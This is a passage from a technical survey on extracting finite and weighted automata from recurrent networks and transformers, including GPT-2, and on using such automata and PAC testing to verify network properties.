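They tried both on the transformer mentioned earlier, which another researcher had trained on balanced parentheses. The unchanged learner produced a two-rule grammar that was exactly the grammar of balanced parentheses, yet in that run the transformer accepted 33 of 78 ill-formed words. With the second version, it accepted 9,535 of 12,001 ill-formed words, of which 4,464 had too many closing parentheses and 5,071 had too many opening ones.

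The perfect grammar does not show that the network rejects unbalanced words, because the unchanged learner queries the network only on balanced words and treats the rest as rejected. With one kind of parenthesis and no other symbols, the well-formed words are exactly the balanced ones, so a network that accepts every word would give the same grammar. da Silva and Yovine tested an artificial acceptor of this kind, with one internal symbol added, and the learner returned a three-rule grammar for it.

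In control runs on 15 visibly pushdown languages, the acceptors correctly rejected all 24,228 ill-formed words. Another artificial acceptor accepted balanced words, with or without one extra closing parenthesis at the front. Every ill-formed word it accepted had too many closing parentheses, so these words gave a good idea of the fault. The transformer's errors included words with too many closing parentheses and words with too many opening ones, and they point to no such simple rule.

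The second version of the learner does include the transformer's errors in its tree automaton, but the result is hard to read. The automaton has 53 states, and the grammar built from it has 259 rules, most of them duplicates or rules that no word can use. This grammar classified the sampled trees for well-formed words the same way as the two-rule one. Da Silva and Yovine leave shrinking the grammar to future work. Shrinking it isn't straightforward, because a visibly pushdown language, unlike a regular one, needn't have a unique smallest automaton.

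## Can the method be applied to language models, which output probabilities?

A language model reads a sequence and gives each symbol, including an end marker, a probability of coming next. The probability of a word is the product of these probabilities along the word. For example, if a model gives *a* probability 0.4 at the start, *b* probability 0.5 after *a*, and the end marker probability 0.1 after *ab*, then the word *ab* has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02.

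L* can query a language model, but it merges two prefixes only if their rows in the table are identical. Rows often match when the entries are yes or no, but probabilities from a neural network almost never agree to the last decimal place, so L* would create a new state for nearly every prefix.

The simplest approach is to keep the number of possible answers small. The DFAs from the 2023 TAYSIR competition, which covered transformers as well as recurrent networks, reproduce only accept or reject decisions. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, by Adriaensen and Maene, studies transformers trained on regular languages. A Moore machine is a DFA with an output at each state, such as the set of symbols that may come next. Rows in L*'s observation table can still match exactly, so the algorithm needs little change, but the resulting machine doesn't show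 how likely each symbol is.

### Automata with probabilities and weights

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) has the states and transitions of a DFA and is in exactly one state at a time. Each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol and the end marker, instead of accepting or rejecting.

A weighted automaton can be in several states at once, to different degrees. An automaton with r states has a start vector α and a final vector β, each with r entries, and an r × r matrix M_σ for each symbol σ. The value of the word *ab* is the product α·M_a·M_b·β, and the values of longer words are computed the same way. A PDFA is the special case in which each row of a matrix has at most one non-zero entry, the probability of that symbol in that state.

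Weighted automata can describe some distributions that PDFAs cannot. Suppose a source picks one of two coins with equal probability, without revealing which, and writes an a for every head until the first tail. The coins land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.5. The probability of another a is 0.70 at the start, 0.76 after one a and 0.81 after two. It keeps rising towards 0.9, because each further a makes it more likely that the first coin was picked. The next-symbol distribution is therefore different after every run of a's, so no PDFA can match the source exactly with its finite number of states. A weighted automaton needs only two states, one per coin.

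Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove that weighted automata compute the same functions as a certain kind of recurrent network without non-linear activations. The network needs exactly one unit per automaton state. Extracting a weighted automaton from a non-linear network therefore means finding a linear substitute for that network.

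### Factorising a table of values

The spectral method fills a table with the model's values for prefixes followed by suffixes, then uses linear algebra to read off the automaton. A small example is the function that counts the a's in a word over {a, b}:

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix *a* |
|---|---|---|
| empty word | 0 | 1 |
| *a* | 1 | 2 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 |
| *aa* | 2 | 3 |

L* would need a new state for *aa*, another for *aaa*, and so on forever. But the row for *aa* is twice the row for *a* minus the row for the empty word, and every further row is also a combination of those two, so the table has rank 2. By a classical theorem, a function has a weighted automaton exactly when the infinite table of all prefixes and suffixes, called its Hankel matrix, has finite rank. The rank is the smallest possible number of states. For yes-or-no answers, a deterministic finite automaton exists exactly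 when the number of different rows is finite, and that number is the smallest possible number of states.

The automaton comes from three small tables:

- H contains the values for the prefixes and suffixes "empty word" and *a*. Its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 2).
- H_a contains the values with an extra a between prefix and suffix. Its rows are (1, 2) and (2, 3).
- H_b does the same with a b, which changes nothing, so H_b equals H.

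The method splits H into a product P·S. The simplest choice here is P = H, with S as the identity matrix. The start vector is then the first row of H, (0, 1). The final vector, P⁻¹ times the first column of H, is (1, 0). Each symbol's matrix is P⁻¹ times its table, so M_b is the identity and M_a has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 2).

The automaton starts with the vector (0, 1). Each a it reads adds 1 to both entries, giving (1, 2), then (2, 3), and so on, while a b leaves the vector unchanged. The final vector picks out the first entry, which is the number of a's. The tables involve words of at most three symbols, but the automaton counts correctly for words of any length.

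Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, applied this method to recurrent networks. A network's values don't follow exact linear relationships, so its table usually has full rank. They therefore use singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into components ordered by size, and keep only the r largest, where the user chooses r.

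Ayache and colleagues trained GRU networks on 48 synthetic problems, with 4 to 23 symbols, and on two real datasets: English verbs spelled out in 33 symbols, and fuel readings from trucks coded in 18. Tables had 300 to 800 prefixes and as many suffixes, and r ranged from 1 to 100. They judge the quality of the approximations to be great, even with small tables. Their computers could not handle some of the larger tables. With 33 symbols the method needs 34 tables, which at 800 by 800 have almost 22 million entries in total.

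The method has two weaknesses for language models. First, the weights can be negative, as in M_a above, and removing the small components may leave an automaton that gives some words a negative probability. Second, word probabilities shrink quickly with length. With an alphabet of ten symbols, the average probability of a 20-symbol word is at most 10⁻²⁰, so nearly all entries in the rows for long prefixes are close to zero, and the rows look alike.

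### Using the network's state to improve the table

Ayache and colleagues fill their table once. They measure how closely the finished automaton matches the network, but don't use the disagreements to improve the table. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a weighted version of L*. It treats the table as closed when every lower row is close to a combination of upper rows, and uses counterexamples to enlarge the table.

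The search for counterexamples uses the network's internal states. Regression on the words tried so far gives a function from the network's state vectors to the automaton's vectors. The search first extends words whose mapped vectors are far from those already tried, and stops exploring areas it has covered well. This approach builds on the directed search for DFAs, which assigns each network state to a cell.

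Okudono and colleagues trained LSTM networks to imitate random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1. The typical error of the extracted automata was about 0.02. When the training words were uniformly random, a plain search through short words did slightly better than their regression-based method in about the same time. The regression helped when the training words excluded certain patterns, as real data usually does. The automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, which makes them attractive replacements.

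Extraction slowed sharply as the alphabet grew. For original automata with ten states and one search setting, it took an average of 338 seconds with 4 symbols, 1,302 with 6 and 5,311 with 10. With 15 symbols, it reached the 10,000-second limit.

Another network gave balanced strings of parentheses a value that rose with nesting depth and gave unbalanced strings zero. The automata extracted from it handled nesting to a depth of one or two, depending on the settings. Weighted automata face the same limit on this language as DFAs.

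### Comparing rows up to a tolerance

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, keep the ordinary L* table but change its entries and the test for whether two rows match. Each entry is the probability of the suffix's last symbol, given the prefix and the rest of the suffix. These probabilities don't shrink as words get longer. The first columns are the single symbols and the end marker, so each row begins with the complete next-symbol distribution. Two rows match if their entries in every column differ by at most a tolerance t.

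Two rows can both match a third without matching each other. With t = 0.15, a probability of 0.1 matches 0.2, which matches 0.3, and so on up to 0.9, so merging every matching pair would put 0.1 and 0.9 in the same state. Weiss and colleagues instead divide the prefixes into groups in which every pair matches, then split the groups further until each symbol leads from each group to a single group. Each group becomes a state, whose probabilities are averages over its prefixes, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each prefix.

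Testing a conjecture involves drawing words from both the language model and the PDFA and comparing their distributions after every prefix. The language model thus provides a natural distribution of words, which the random tests for acceptors lacked. This distribution is still wrong for some purposes, because users write prompts that the model itself would rarely produce.

The PDFAs learned from recurrent networks often predicted the networks' next-symbol choices and rankings better than weighted automata learned with the spectral method did. A PDFA's probabilities are also never negative and always add up to one.

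A PDFA can be close to the network at every step and still give a whole word a very different probability. If the network gives each symbol of a 20-symbol word a probability of 0.5 and the PDFA gives it 0.6, every step is within a tolerance of 0.1, but the PDFA overestimates the word's probability by a factor of 38. A fixed tolerance t also misses differences in rare symbols. With tens of thousands of symbols, nearly all the probabilities are far below any practical t, so only the few most likely symbols affect whether two rows match.

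### Why grouping by closeness is ambiguous

Requiring every pair in a group to match prevents the worst mergers, but it still leaves a choice of how to form the groups. An example adapted from *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) shows that this choice matters. A model over the single symbol *a* assigns the next *a* a probability of 0.4 at the start, 0.5 after one *a*, and 0.6 after two or more. With t = 0.15, the value 0.5 matches both 0.4 and 0.6, but those two don't match each other.

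- If 0.5 joins 0.4, the empty word and *a* share a group. Adding an a leads to *a*, in the same group, and to *aa*, in the other. The learner has to split the group and ends up with three states.
- If 0.5 joins 0.6, then *a* and *aa* share a group. Adding an a leads to *aa* and *aaa*, which are both in that group. Two states are enough.

The same answers from the same model can therefore give automata of different sizes. Neither is the smallest possible, since a single state with a probability of 0.5 is always within 0.15 of the model.

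Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine replace closeness with an equivalence, a relation in which two things that match a third also match each other. One such equivalence divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two distributions as equivalent if each symbol's probability falls in the same interval in both. Another compares only which r symbols are most likely. Two prefixes belong to the same class if their distributions remain equivalent after every continuation.

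This relation is a congruence: appending the same symbol to two equivalent prefixes keeps them equivalent. Each prefix belongs to exactly one class, as with the Myhill–Nerode classes of a language, so there is only one way to group the prefixes. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine prove that if there are finitely many classes and equivalence queries are answered correctly, their version of L* terminates and returns a PDFA that is equivalent to the model and has the fewest possible states.

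The result still depends on κ. In the example, with κ = 3, all three probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so one state is enough. With κ = 7, they fall in three different intervals and the PDFA needs three states. A larger κ guarantees a closer match, because equivalent probabilities differ by at most 1/κ.

Intervals can separate nearly equal probabilities, a problem that a tolerance avoids. With κ = 3, 0.333 and 0.334 count as different because they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, while 0.34 and 0.66 count as the same. Weiss and colleagues had considered intervals but rejected them because they might be too aggressive near the edges. If a trained network's probabilities hover around a boundary, the extracted automaton could need many extra states for differences that don't matter.

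Tolerance can fail completely in other cases. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine construct a model in which the probability of another "a" is 0.4 after certain numbers of a's and 0.6 after all others. The gaps between the numbers that give 0.4 keep growing, as in 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. One state with a probability of 0.5 is again within 0.15 of the model throughout. But no two prefixes with a probability of 0.4 can share a group, because some continuation leads one of them to 0.4 and the other to 0.6. No learner that builds such groups can find the one-state answer. The interval method finds it with κ = 3 but never finishes with κ = 7.

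### GPT-2 inside a small automaton

Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, applied the interval method to GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. They described only part of what the model can write, using a guiding automaton that determines which symbols are allowed at each step and sets the probabilities of all others to zero. The guide has much the same role as the region in LEXR, but it changes the model's distribution instead of only limiting the explanation.

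If the user also keeps only the two most likely symbols at each step, all other symbols get probability zero. The end marker may be one of them, and then the model may never stop. In one example from Carrasco and colleagues, the probability that the model never stops is 0.7. They therefore treat two distributions as equal only if the same symbols have probability zero in both, and their learner doesn't explore continuations that can't occur. On random PDFAs of about 1,000 states, it was about 24 times as fast as the standard version.

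GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so applying the method requires choosing how the guide's symbols map to tokens. The word "medicine" is one token if a space precedes it, but three ("med", "ic" and "ine") if not. Without the space, the symbol's probability is the product of the three token probabilities.

This detail changed the results of an experiment on gender bias. The guide allowed sentences beginning "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten subjects. The learner kept the two likeliest subjects and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one:

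| Sentence | With a space before each word | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The man … | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman … | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Engineering appears only for the man when the spaces are included, and only for the woman when they are left out. The version with spaces is closer to ordinary text, so it probably reflects the model's associations better. But a reader who saw only one of the two PDFAs could not tell how much the tokenizer had affected it.

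In another experiment, the guide allowed only numbers between 0 and 1, written one digit at a time. With κ = 100 and 30 seconds of learning, Carrasco and colleagues extracted a PDFA and drew 10,000 numbers from it and from GPT-2. Standard statistical tests found no significant difference between the two samples in the numbers (p-values of 0.49 to 0.86) or their lengths (0.99). Such tests can't prove that two distributions are the same, but samples this large would probably have revealed any substantial difference.

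The match was worse when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. After 300 seconds of learning, the PDFA still matched GPT-2 on the first digit (p = 0.76), while Outlines, an existing tool for guiding language models, did not. But finer tests on the numbers and their lengths showed clear differences between the PDFA and GPT-2. Even these 994 tokens are only 2% of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary.

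### Can a transformer be converted into a weighted automaton?

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a general way to convert decoder-only transformers, the type used for most language models, into weighted automata. It rewrites the transformer as a recurrent network, then applies the spectral method to that network.

Their formal definition covers much less than a real transformer. It has one attention layer, no information about positions, and a single number as its output. Attention computes a weighted average over the tokens read so far:

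output = Σ vᵢ·exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

Here vᵢ and kᵢ are vectors that depend on token i, and the vector q depends on the last token. The output doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before the last one, so it is the same for *abc* and *bac*.

The recurrent network keeps a running average and a running total of the weights. This raises two problems, both fixable for the one-layer model. First, the weights depend on the last token, which the network reads only at the end. It could keep a separate average for each possible last token, but then its state grows with the vocabulary. Second, the formulas divide by the total twice. If two tokens each have a value of 1 and a weight of 1, attention outputs 1, but the printed formulas give one half. Leaving out the final division corrects this.

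The step from the recurrent network to an automaton can only be approximate. If all the weights are equal and v is 1 for a and 0 for b, the output is the share of a's in the word. When the prefix is an a followed by i b's and the suffix is j b's, that share is 1/(i + j + 1). The square tables of these values are Hilbert matrices, which have full rank at every size, so the Hankel matrix has infinite rank. By the theorem above, no weighted automaton computes even this average for words of every length.

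Agarwal and colleagues accordingly guarantee a close match only on words of up to θ tokens, with an error that depends on how much of the table the r largest components leave out. Their theorem doesn't limit how many states a good match needs, and r could be as large as the number of words of up to θ tokens. The table has a row and a column for every such word:

| Symbols | θ | Rows | Entries in the table |
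|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 364 | 132,496 |
| 10 | 5 | 111,111 | 12 billion |
| 50,257 (GPT-2) | 1 | 50,258 | 2.5 billion |
| 50,257 (GPT-2) | 2 | 2.5 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

The method also needs another table of the same size for every symbol. Agarwal and colleagues name this growth as the main obstacle and have not run the method on real transformers. They suggest sampling the table, as Ayache and colleagues did, instead of filling it, but the guarantee for the full table would not automatically apply to a sampled one.

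They also describe a test of whether a language model's output distribution is within ε of a known weighted automaton's, using only samples of the model's text. The proof has a gap because the test relies on a procedure that is guaranteed to tell distances below ε/3 from distances above ε, but has no guarantee for distances in between. The procedure may therefore reject a model at distance ε/2, which should pass.

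### Does the transformer have states to find?

Black-box methods can return an automaton even if nothing inside the network resembles its states. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) looked for such states inside networks trained on data from a known hidden Markov model, so the correct states were known. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. This one had four states and six symbols, and the data came in three versions that differed in how much the symbols revealed about the hidden state.

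X trained 15 small two-layer transformers, all of which predicted the next symbol almost as well as the best possible predictor. X then grouped their internal vectors into four clusters, matched the clusters to the true states, and estimated the probabilities of moving between them. The table gives the distance from the true transition probabilities, where 0 means a perfect match:

| How much the symbols reveal | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
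|---|---|---|---|
| a lot | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| some | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| little | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols revealed little about the hidden state, the clusters were no better than shuffled ones, even though the networks predicted almost perfectly. This is probably because a good predictor can't know the hidden state and has to track how probable each of the four states is. Those probabilities vary continuously, like the vector of a weighted automaton, so four clusters can't represent them.

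The first row shows a problem with extracting automata from internal vectors. Clusters from an untrained network gave almost the same transitions as clusters from a trained one, so recovering the right automaton didn't show that training had produced it. X also replaced internal vectors with others from the same cluster or a different one. When the symbols revealed a lot, vectors from a different cluster changed the output much more than vectors from the same one, so the clusters mattered to the computation.

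### The distance to current models

None of these experiments extracted an automaton from an unrestricted large language model:

| Source | Network | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ayache and colleagues | GRU networks | up to 33 |
| Okudono and colleagues | LSTM networks with 50 units per layer | up to 15 |
| Carrasco and colleagues | GPT-2 with a guide | 10 digits, or 994 numeric tokens |
| X | two-layer transformers | 6 |

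In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues still described automata-based verification of practical language models as "elusive". GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and many newer models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens.

The alphabet alone makes the L* table large. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the bound given earlier for yes-or-no queries is about five million queries for an automaton with only ten states. Ten states would be far too few, because an automaton for a model that uses only the last two tokens can need 2.5 billion, one for each pair, and current models use many thousands of tokens of context.

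Another difficulty is that methods that compare next-symbol distributions need a probability for every symbol, while many commercial services return only text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. One of the equivalences that Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine allow compares only the most likely symbols, which would suit such services better. For now, the realistic target is a narrow task with a small guide, such as writing a number or choosing from a short list. The automaton then describes the model's behaviour only on that task.

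## Can the extracted description be used to verify the network?

Verifying a network means checking that every word it accepts satisfies some property P, which doesn't require a complete description of the network. For the online shop, P could be "nobody buys from an empty cart". Reading an extracted automaton isn't enough to check this, because most of the automata that Mayr extracted from the shop network followed the rule in a case where the network broke it.

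P can be a single property that every word in the intended language must have. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues give the example of XML documents in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. A DFA can't fully check their nesting, but it can check that every opening tag is followed later by a closing tag of the same name. A network that accepts a document without this property has made a mistake. P can also be an LTL formula, because every LTL formula over finite words has an equivalent DFA. To look for words that the network wrongly rejects, the user swaps its accept and reject verdicts and runs the same kind of check.

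### Three ways to check a property

The simplest method is random testing, also called statistical model checking. It draws random words and checks whether the network accepts any that violate P. Any such word is a real error. If a large enough sample contains none, the method outputs that the network satisfies P, with a PAC guarantee that such errors make up less than a share ε of random words. Khmelnitsky and colleagues choose symbols uniformly and end the word with probability p at each step, so the average length is 1/p − 1.

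Another method is to extract a DFA and then model-check it. The checker runs the extracted DFA alongside a DFA for the property P on the same symbols, and looks for a reachable pair of states in which the extracted DFA accepts and the DFA for P rejects. With 26 states in one DFA and 30 in the other, there are at most 780 pairs, so the search is quick. It covers words of every length and needs no queries to the network. But the result applies only to the extracted DFA. A violating word may be a false alarm because the network rejects it, and the network may make errors that the DFA doesn't reproduce.

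Property-directed verification does both jobs at once. It adapts black-box checking, which Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis developed for finite-state systems, and works as follows:

1. L* fills its table with the network's verdicts and builds a conjecture.
2. The model checker looks for a word that the conjecture accepts although it violates P.
3. If there is one, the method runs it through the network. If the network accepts it too, the word is a real error and the method returns it. If the network rejects it, the conjecture is wrong about this word, and L* uses it as a counterexample.
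4. If the conjecture satisfies P, the method draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the conjecture rejects. L* uses any such word as a counterexample. If there is none, the method reports that the network satisfies P.

The third step takes one query and always helps, because it yields either an error or a better conjecture. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) explains that model checking comes before the random test because it tests a necessary condition for equivalence and the random test is inefficient. The random test can ignore words that only the conjecture accepts, because if the conjecture accepts every word the network accepts, and every word the conjecture accepts satisfies P, then the network satisfies P.

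Suppose a network should accept the words that contain *ab*, but also accepts those that contain *ac*, and P is F b. The first conjecture rejects every word, so it satisfies P. Suppose the random test then finds *ab*, which the network is right to accept. From this word L* builds the three-state DFA for words containing *ab*, except that both b and c lead from state 1 to the accepting state. The model checker finds that this DFA accepts *ac*, which has no b. The network accepts *ac* too, which confirms the error without the random test having to draw a word that violates P.

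### From one error to a family

The conjecture can also show how to construct more errors. In this example, reading another *a* in state 1 leads back to state 1, so *aac*, *aaac* and so on should all be errors too.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues automate this step. At each position in the error word, they look for loops that return both the conjecture and the DFA for P to the states they were in. They insert each loop 1, 2, and so on up to 100 times, and run the resulting 100 words through the network. If the network accepts more than 20 of them, they report a "faulty flow". All 100 words violate P, because the loop leaves the DFA for P in the same state, but they have to query the network to find out whether it accepts them.

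In one case the error was *abcee* and the loop was *abce*. The network accepted the word with the loop repeated any number of times from 1 to 100. A loop like this points to a pattern in what the network has learned, which a single long random word rarely does.

### How many random words?

For the random test, Khmelnitsky and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a sample size of

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

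In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) use γ in place of δ. Their algorithm gives the correct sample size, but their proof swaps ε and γ.

The slip matters when ε and δ differ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the correct formula gives 1.84 million words, and the swapped one gives 1,520. A network that errs on exactly 0.1% of random words would pass the shorter test about 22% of the time, not 5%. The published experiments are unaffected because they always set ε and δ equal.

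Even the correct formula gives a far larger sample of words than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality is meant for estimating a proportion, whereas this test ends at the first error. The smaller PAC sample that Bounded-L* uses is enough, and both methods that learn a DFA used it in the experiments. With ε and δ at 0.0005, the first PAC test takes about 16,600 words, while Hoeffding's formula requires 16.6 million.

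### The benchmark

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over a five-letter alphabet and trained an LSTM network on each. They kept only networks with more than 95% accuracy on the training words. They created the properties to check by turning some of each DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones. This gave 138 properties that the intended languages satisfy, so any violation is the network's mistake. They limited each run to ten minutes.

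| Method | Average time | Properties with an error found | Average length of the error | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then model checking | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting a DFA first was the worst choice. It produced final DFAs that averaged 319 states, against 26 for the property-directed method, and made about 130 times as many queries. Most of that work went into parts of the network's language that were irrelevant to the property.

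Random testing compares better with the property-directed method than its slower times suggest. It found more errors, and for at least 13 properties it found an error that the property-directed method missed. It was slower partly because its sample size was inflated. At an average of about 3,100 words per second, it could test only 1.9 million words in ten minutes, so it could find errors but probably never completed a test and reported that a property held.

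The property-directed method's real advantages are its short errors and the loops. It found faulty flows for 81 of its 109 errors.

The number of errors found also depends on how the random words are chosen. In the 2022 experiments, Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three sources of words for the fourth step, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. Ordinary random words revealed 94 errors in an average of 89 seconds. Words generated from the current conjecture, some accepted and some rejected, revealed 109 errors in 38 seconds. A search guided by how close the network's output was to its decision threshold found only 30 errors. However, like Muškardin's guided tests, words generated from the conjecture give no PAC guarantee for a fixed distribution.

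The method also found errors in networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, for use in tracing infections. The data came from seven records of who met whom and when, in places such as a hospital and a school. In a valid chain, each meeting happens after the previous one. The networks were checked against a weaker property, which requires only that any two neighbours in the chain met at some point.

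The networks were 99% accurate on average, but all seven violated the property. The property-directed method found a two-person error in each network using a two-state conjecture, and took 0.41 seconds on average. Random testing took 0.48 seconds. The errors it found averaged 13 symbols, mostly because one had 71, while the other six had between two and seven. The training chains had 5 to 15 people, so the two-person errors may be partly because the networks had never seen such short chains.

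### Robustness

A network is robust around a word if every word within a small number r of changes gets the same verdict. A DFA can express this property, so the same algorithm can check it. Listing the words instead quickly becomes impractical as they get longer. With a two-letter alphabet, a 50-letter word has 2.4 million neighbours that differ from it in at most five places, and a 500-letter word has 258 billion.

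Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this with ε and δ at 0.01 on two simple regular languages, and also on the alternating bit protocol and the online shop. For the protocol and the shop, a change meant inserting a dummy symbol that should have no effect. On the simple languages, the property-directed method took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 for randomly altering the word and 32.5 for sampling from an automaton for the neighbourhood. On the protocol and the shop, the property-directed method usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of word length, while sampling times grew in proportion to word length.

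All three methods reported that every network was robust, so the experiment compares their speed but doesn't show that they would detect a network that isn't robust.

The definition of robustness is also weak, because it only requires the misclassified neighbours to have a total probability below ε among all words, not among the neighbours. The neighbours of a 50-letter word make up only about two billionths of all 50-letter words over a two-letter alphabet, so a network that misclassifies all of them would still count as robust. The certificate is informative only if the random words come from the neighbourhood, as they did in both sampling methods.

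### Learning the violations directly

Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, run Bounded-L* on the set of errors, which are the words that the network accepts and that violate P, so they don't need a description of the network itself. To answer a membership query, the program runs the network on the word, checks the word against P, and answers "yes" if the word is an error.

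Checking the network one word at a time needs no model checker, so the property P can be anything that gives a verdict on a single word, such as a short program, a context-free grammar or another network. It is easy to check whether a context-free grammar generates a given word, but checking an extracted DFA against the grammar may be impossible, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a context-free grammar generates every word a DFA accepts.

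If the learned automaton accepts any word, the network certainly violates P. L* makes a state accepting only if the table has a 1 under the empty suffix for that state's prefix. That 1 is the answer to a membership query, so the network accepted that prefix and the prefix violates P. The proof covers only the words with a 1 in the table. The automaton only approximates the set of errors, so some of the other words it accepts may be false alarms.

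An automaton that accepts nothing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that neither the few words in L*'s table nor a random sample contained an error. Errors may still exist if they are rare in the distribution. When L*'s first conjecture rejects everything and passes, the method has done little more than random testing.

The checker itself can therefore miss a violation but can't report a false one. The same is true of property-directed verification, because it uses the network to confirm every violation it reports. Extraction followed by model checking can make both kinds of error.

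### The case studies

*Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) extends the method and applies it to several more problems, with five runs for each setting.

| Network | Property of accepted words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parentheses of one type | balanced | no error found |
| Parentheses of two types | balanced | error found in one run out of five at each setting |
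| Online shop | no purchase from an empty cart | violated |
| Online shop | no two purchases in a row | violated |
| Cruise controller | no braking unless the driver has accelerated since last braking | no error found |
| Hadoop server logs | no message type that was absent from the normal training logs | violated |
| Hadoop server logs | message types 4 and 21 occur at most five times in total | no error found |
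| DNA sequences | contain a TATA box, a stretch rich in A and T | no error found |

The network for two types of parentheses illustrates one-sided error. With ε and δ at 0.005, one of five runs on this network found a word that the network wrongly accepts, after 90 seconds. The other four runs together took less than 0.03 seconds and missed the violation. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows errors on up to 0.5% of random words.

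On the cruise controller, learning the errors directly avoided false alarms. It took less than a second per run and raised no alarm. Mayr and colleagues also extracted DFAs from this network, and five of the seven that finished within the time limit violated the property. The network rejected every violating word that the model checker produced. For each of these DFAs, they then drew two million random words and found no violating word that both the network and the DFA accepted.

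For the online shop, Mayr and colleagues added sequences that break both rules to the training data to see whether the method would find them. It took an average of 0.7 to 3.9 seconds, depending on the setting, to find the first purchase from an empty cart. The learned automaton also showed that this rule was broken whenever a customer opened a session, viewed the available products and then bought. The first violation of the second rule took longer to find, at 37 to 81 seconds on average.

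The Hadoop network predicts the next message in a log, and a program labels the log normal if its total probability is above 0.0000002. On 33,600 test logs, the program never labelled an abnormal log normal. But every run of a direct search found logs that the program labelled normal even though they contained message types absent from the normal training logs. The email networks that LEXR examined also had good test scores despite a mistake that a direct search could find.

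The "no error found" result on the same network is very weak evidence. A log must have at least six messages to break the rule about types 4 and 21. The probabilities of all logs of a given length add up to at most one, so fewer than five million logs of any one length can be above the threshold. There are 500 billion possible logs with eight messages. If the random logs used all 29 message types equally often, fewer than three in a million could be errors, whatever the network had learned. The larger of the two tests used 8,295 logs, so it would almost certainly have found no errors.

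The DNA result has a similar limitation. With ε and δ set to 0.0001, the test used 105,967 random sequences and found none that lacked a TATA box but were accepted by the network. A network that rejects every sequence would also pass this test. Mayr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the network was a probably correct approximation of the property, but that conclusion would also require testing whether the network accepts the sequences that do have a TATA box.

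The method can also compare two networks by treating any word they disagree on as an error. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on the fifth Tomita grammar and another on part of the same language. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001, neither network seemed to accept any word outside the grammar. The researchers then learned an automaton for the words on which the networks disagree. It accepted at least one word, so the networks certainly differ. For example, only the second network rejects the empty word.

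### Proofs from inside the network

White-box verification can prove with certainty that a network satisfies a property. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies it to recurrent networks used as controllers, such as one that moves a cart to balance a pole. The network reads measurements instead of symbols, and the LTL formula describes the environment, for example "the pole's angle always stays below this limit". The formula must hold for every starting state and everything the environment might do.

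The method needs the network's weights, and it requires both the network and the environment to be piecewise linear, meaning that every function involved is made of straight-line pieces. Networks with ReLU activations meet this requirement. The environments in the experiments involve trigonometric functions, so Hosseini and colleagues replaced these with linear approximations. The proofs apply to the approximated environments.

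Checking whether a network satisfies a formula is decidable if the formula covers a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues write every step as linear constraints, some with integer variables, and use a solver to determine whether any values violate the formula. A faster method calculates only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity at each step, but these limits can be too loose. In one small example, a unit's value is always 0, but the calculated upper limit rises by 1 at every step, so this method can't prove that the value is at most 2 after three steps, while the exact solver can.

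No algorithm can decide every formula about an unlimited future, as Hosseini and colleagues prove. Two techniques settle some cases:

- An invariant is a set of states that includes every starting state and that no step can leave. If φ is true throughout the set, then G φ holds forever.
- A lasso is a path that returns to an earlier state without φ ever having been true. The system could repeat the loop forever, so F φ is not guaranteed.

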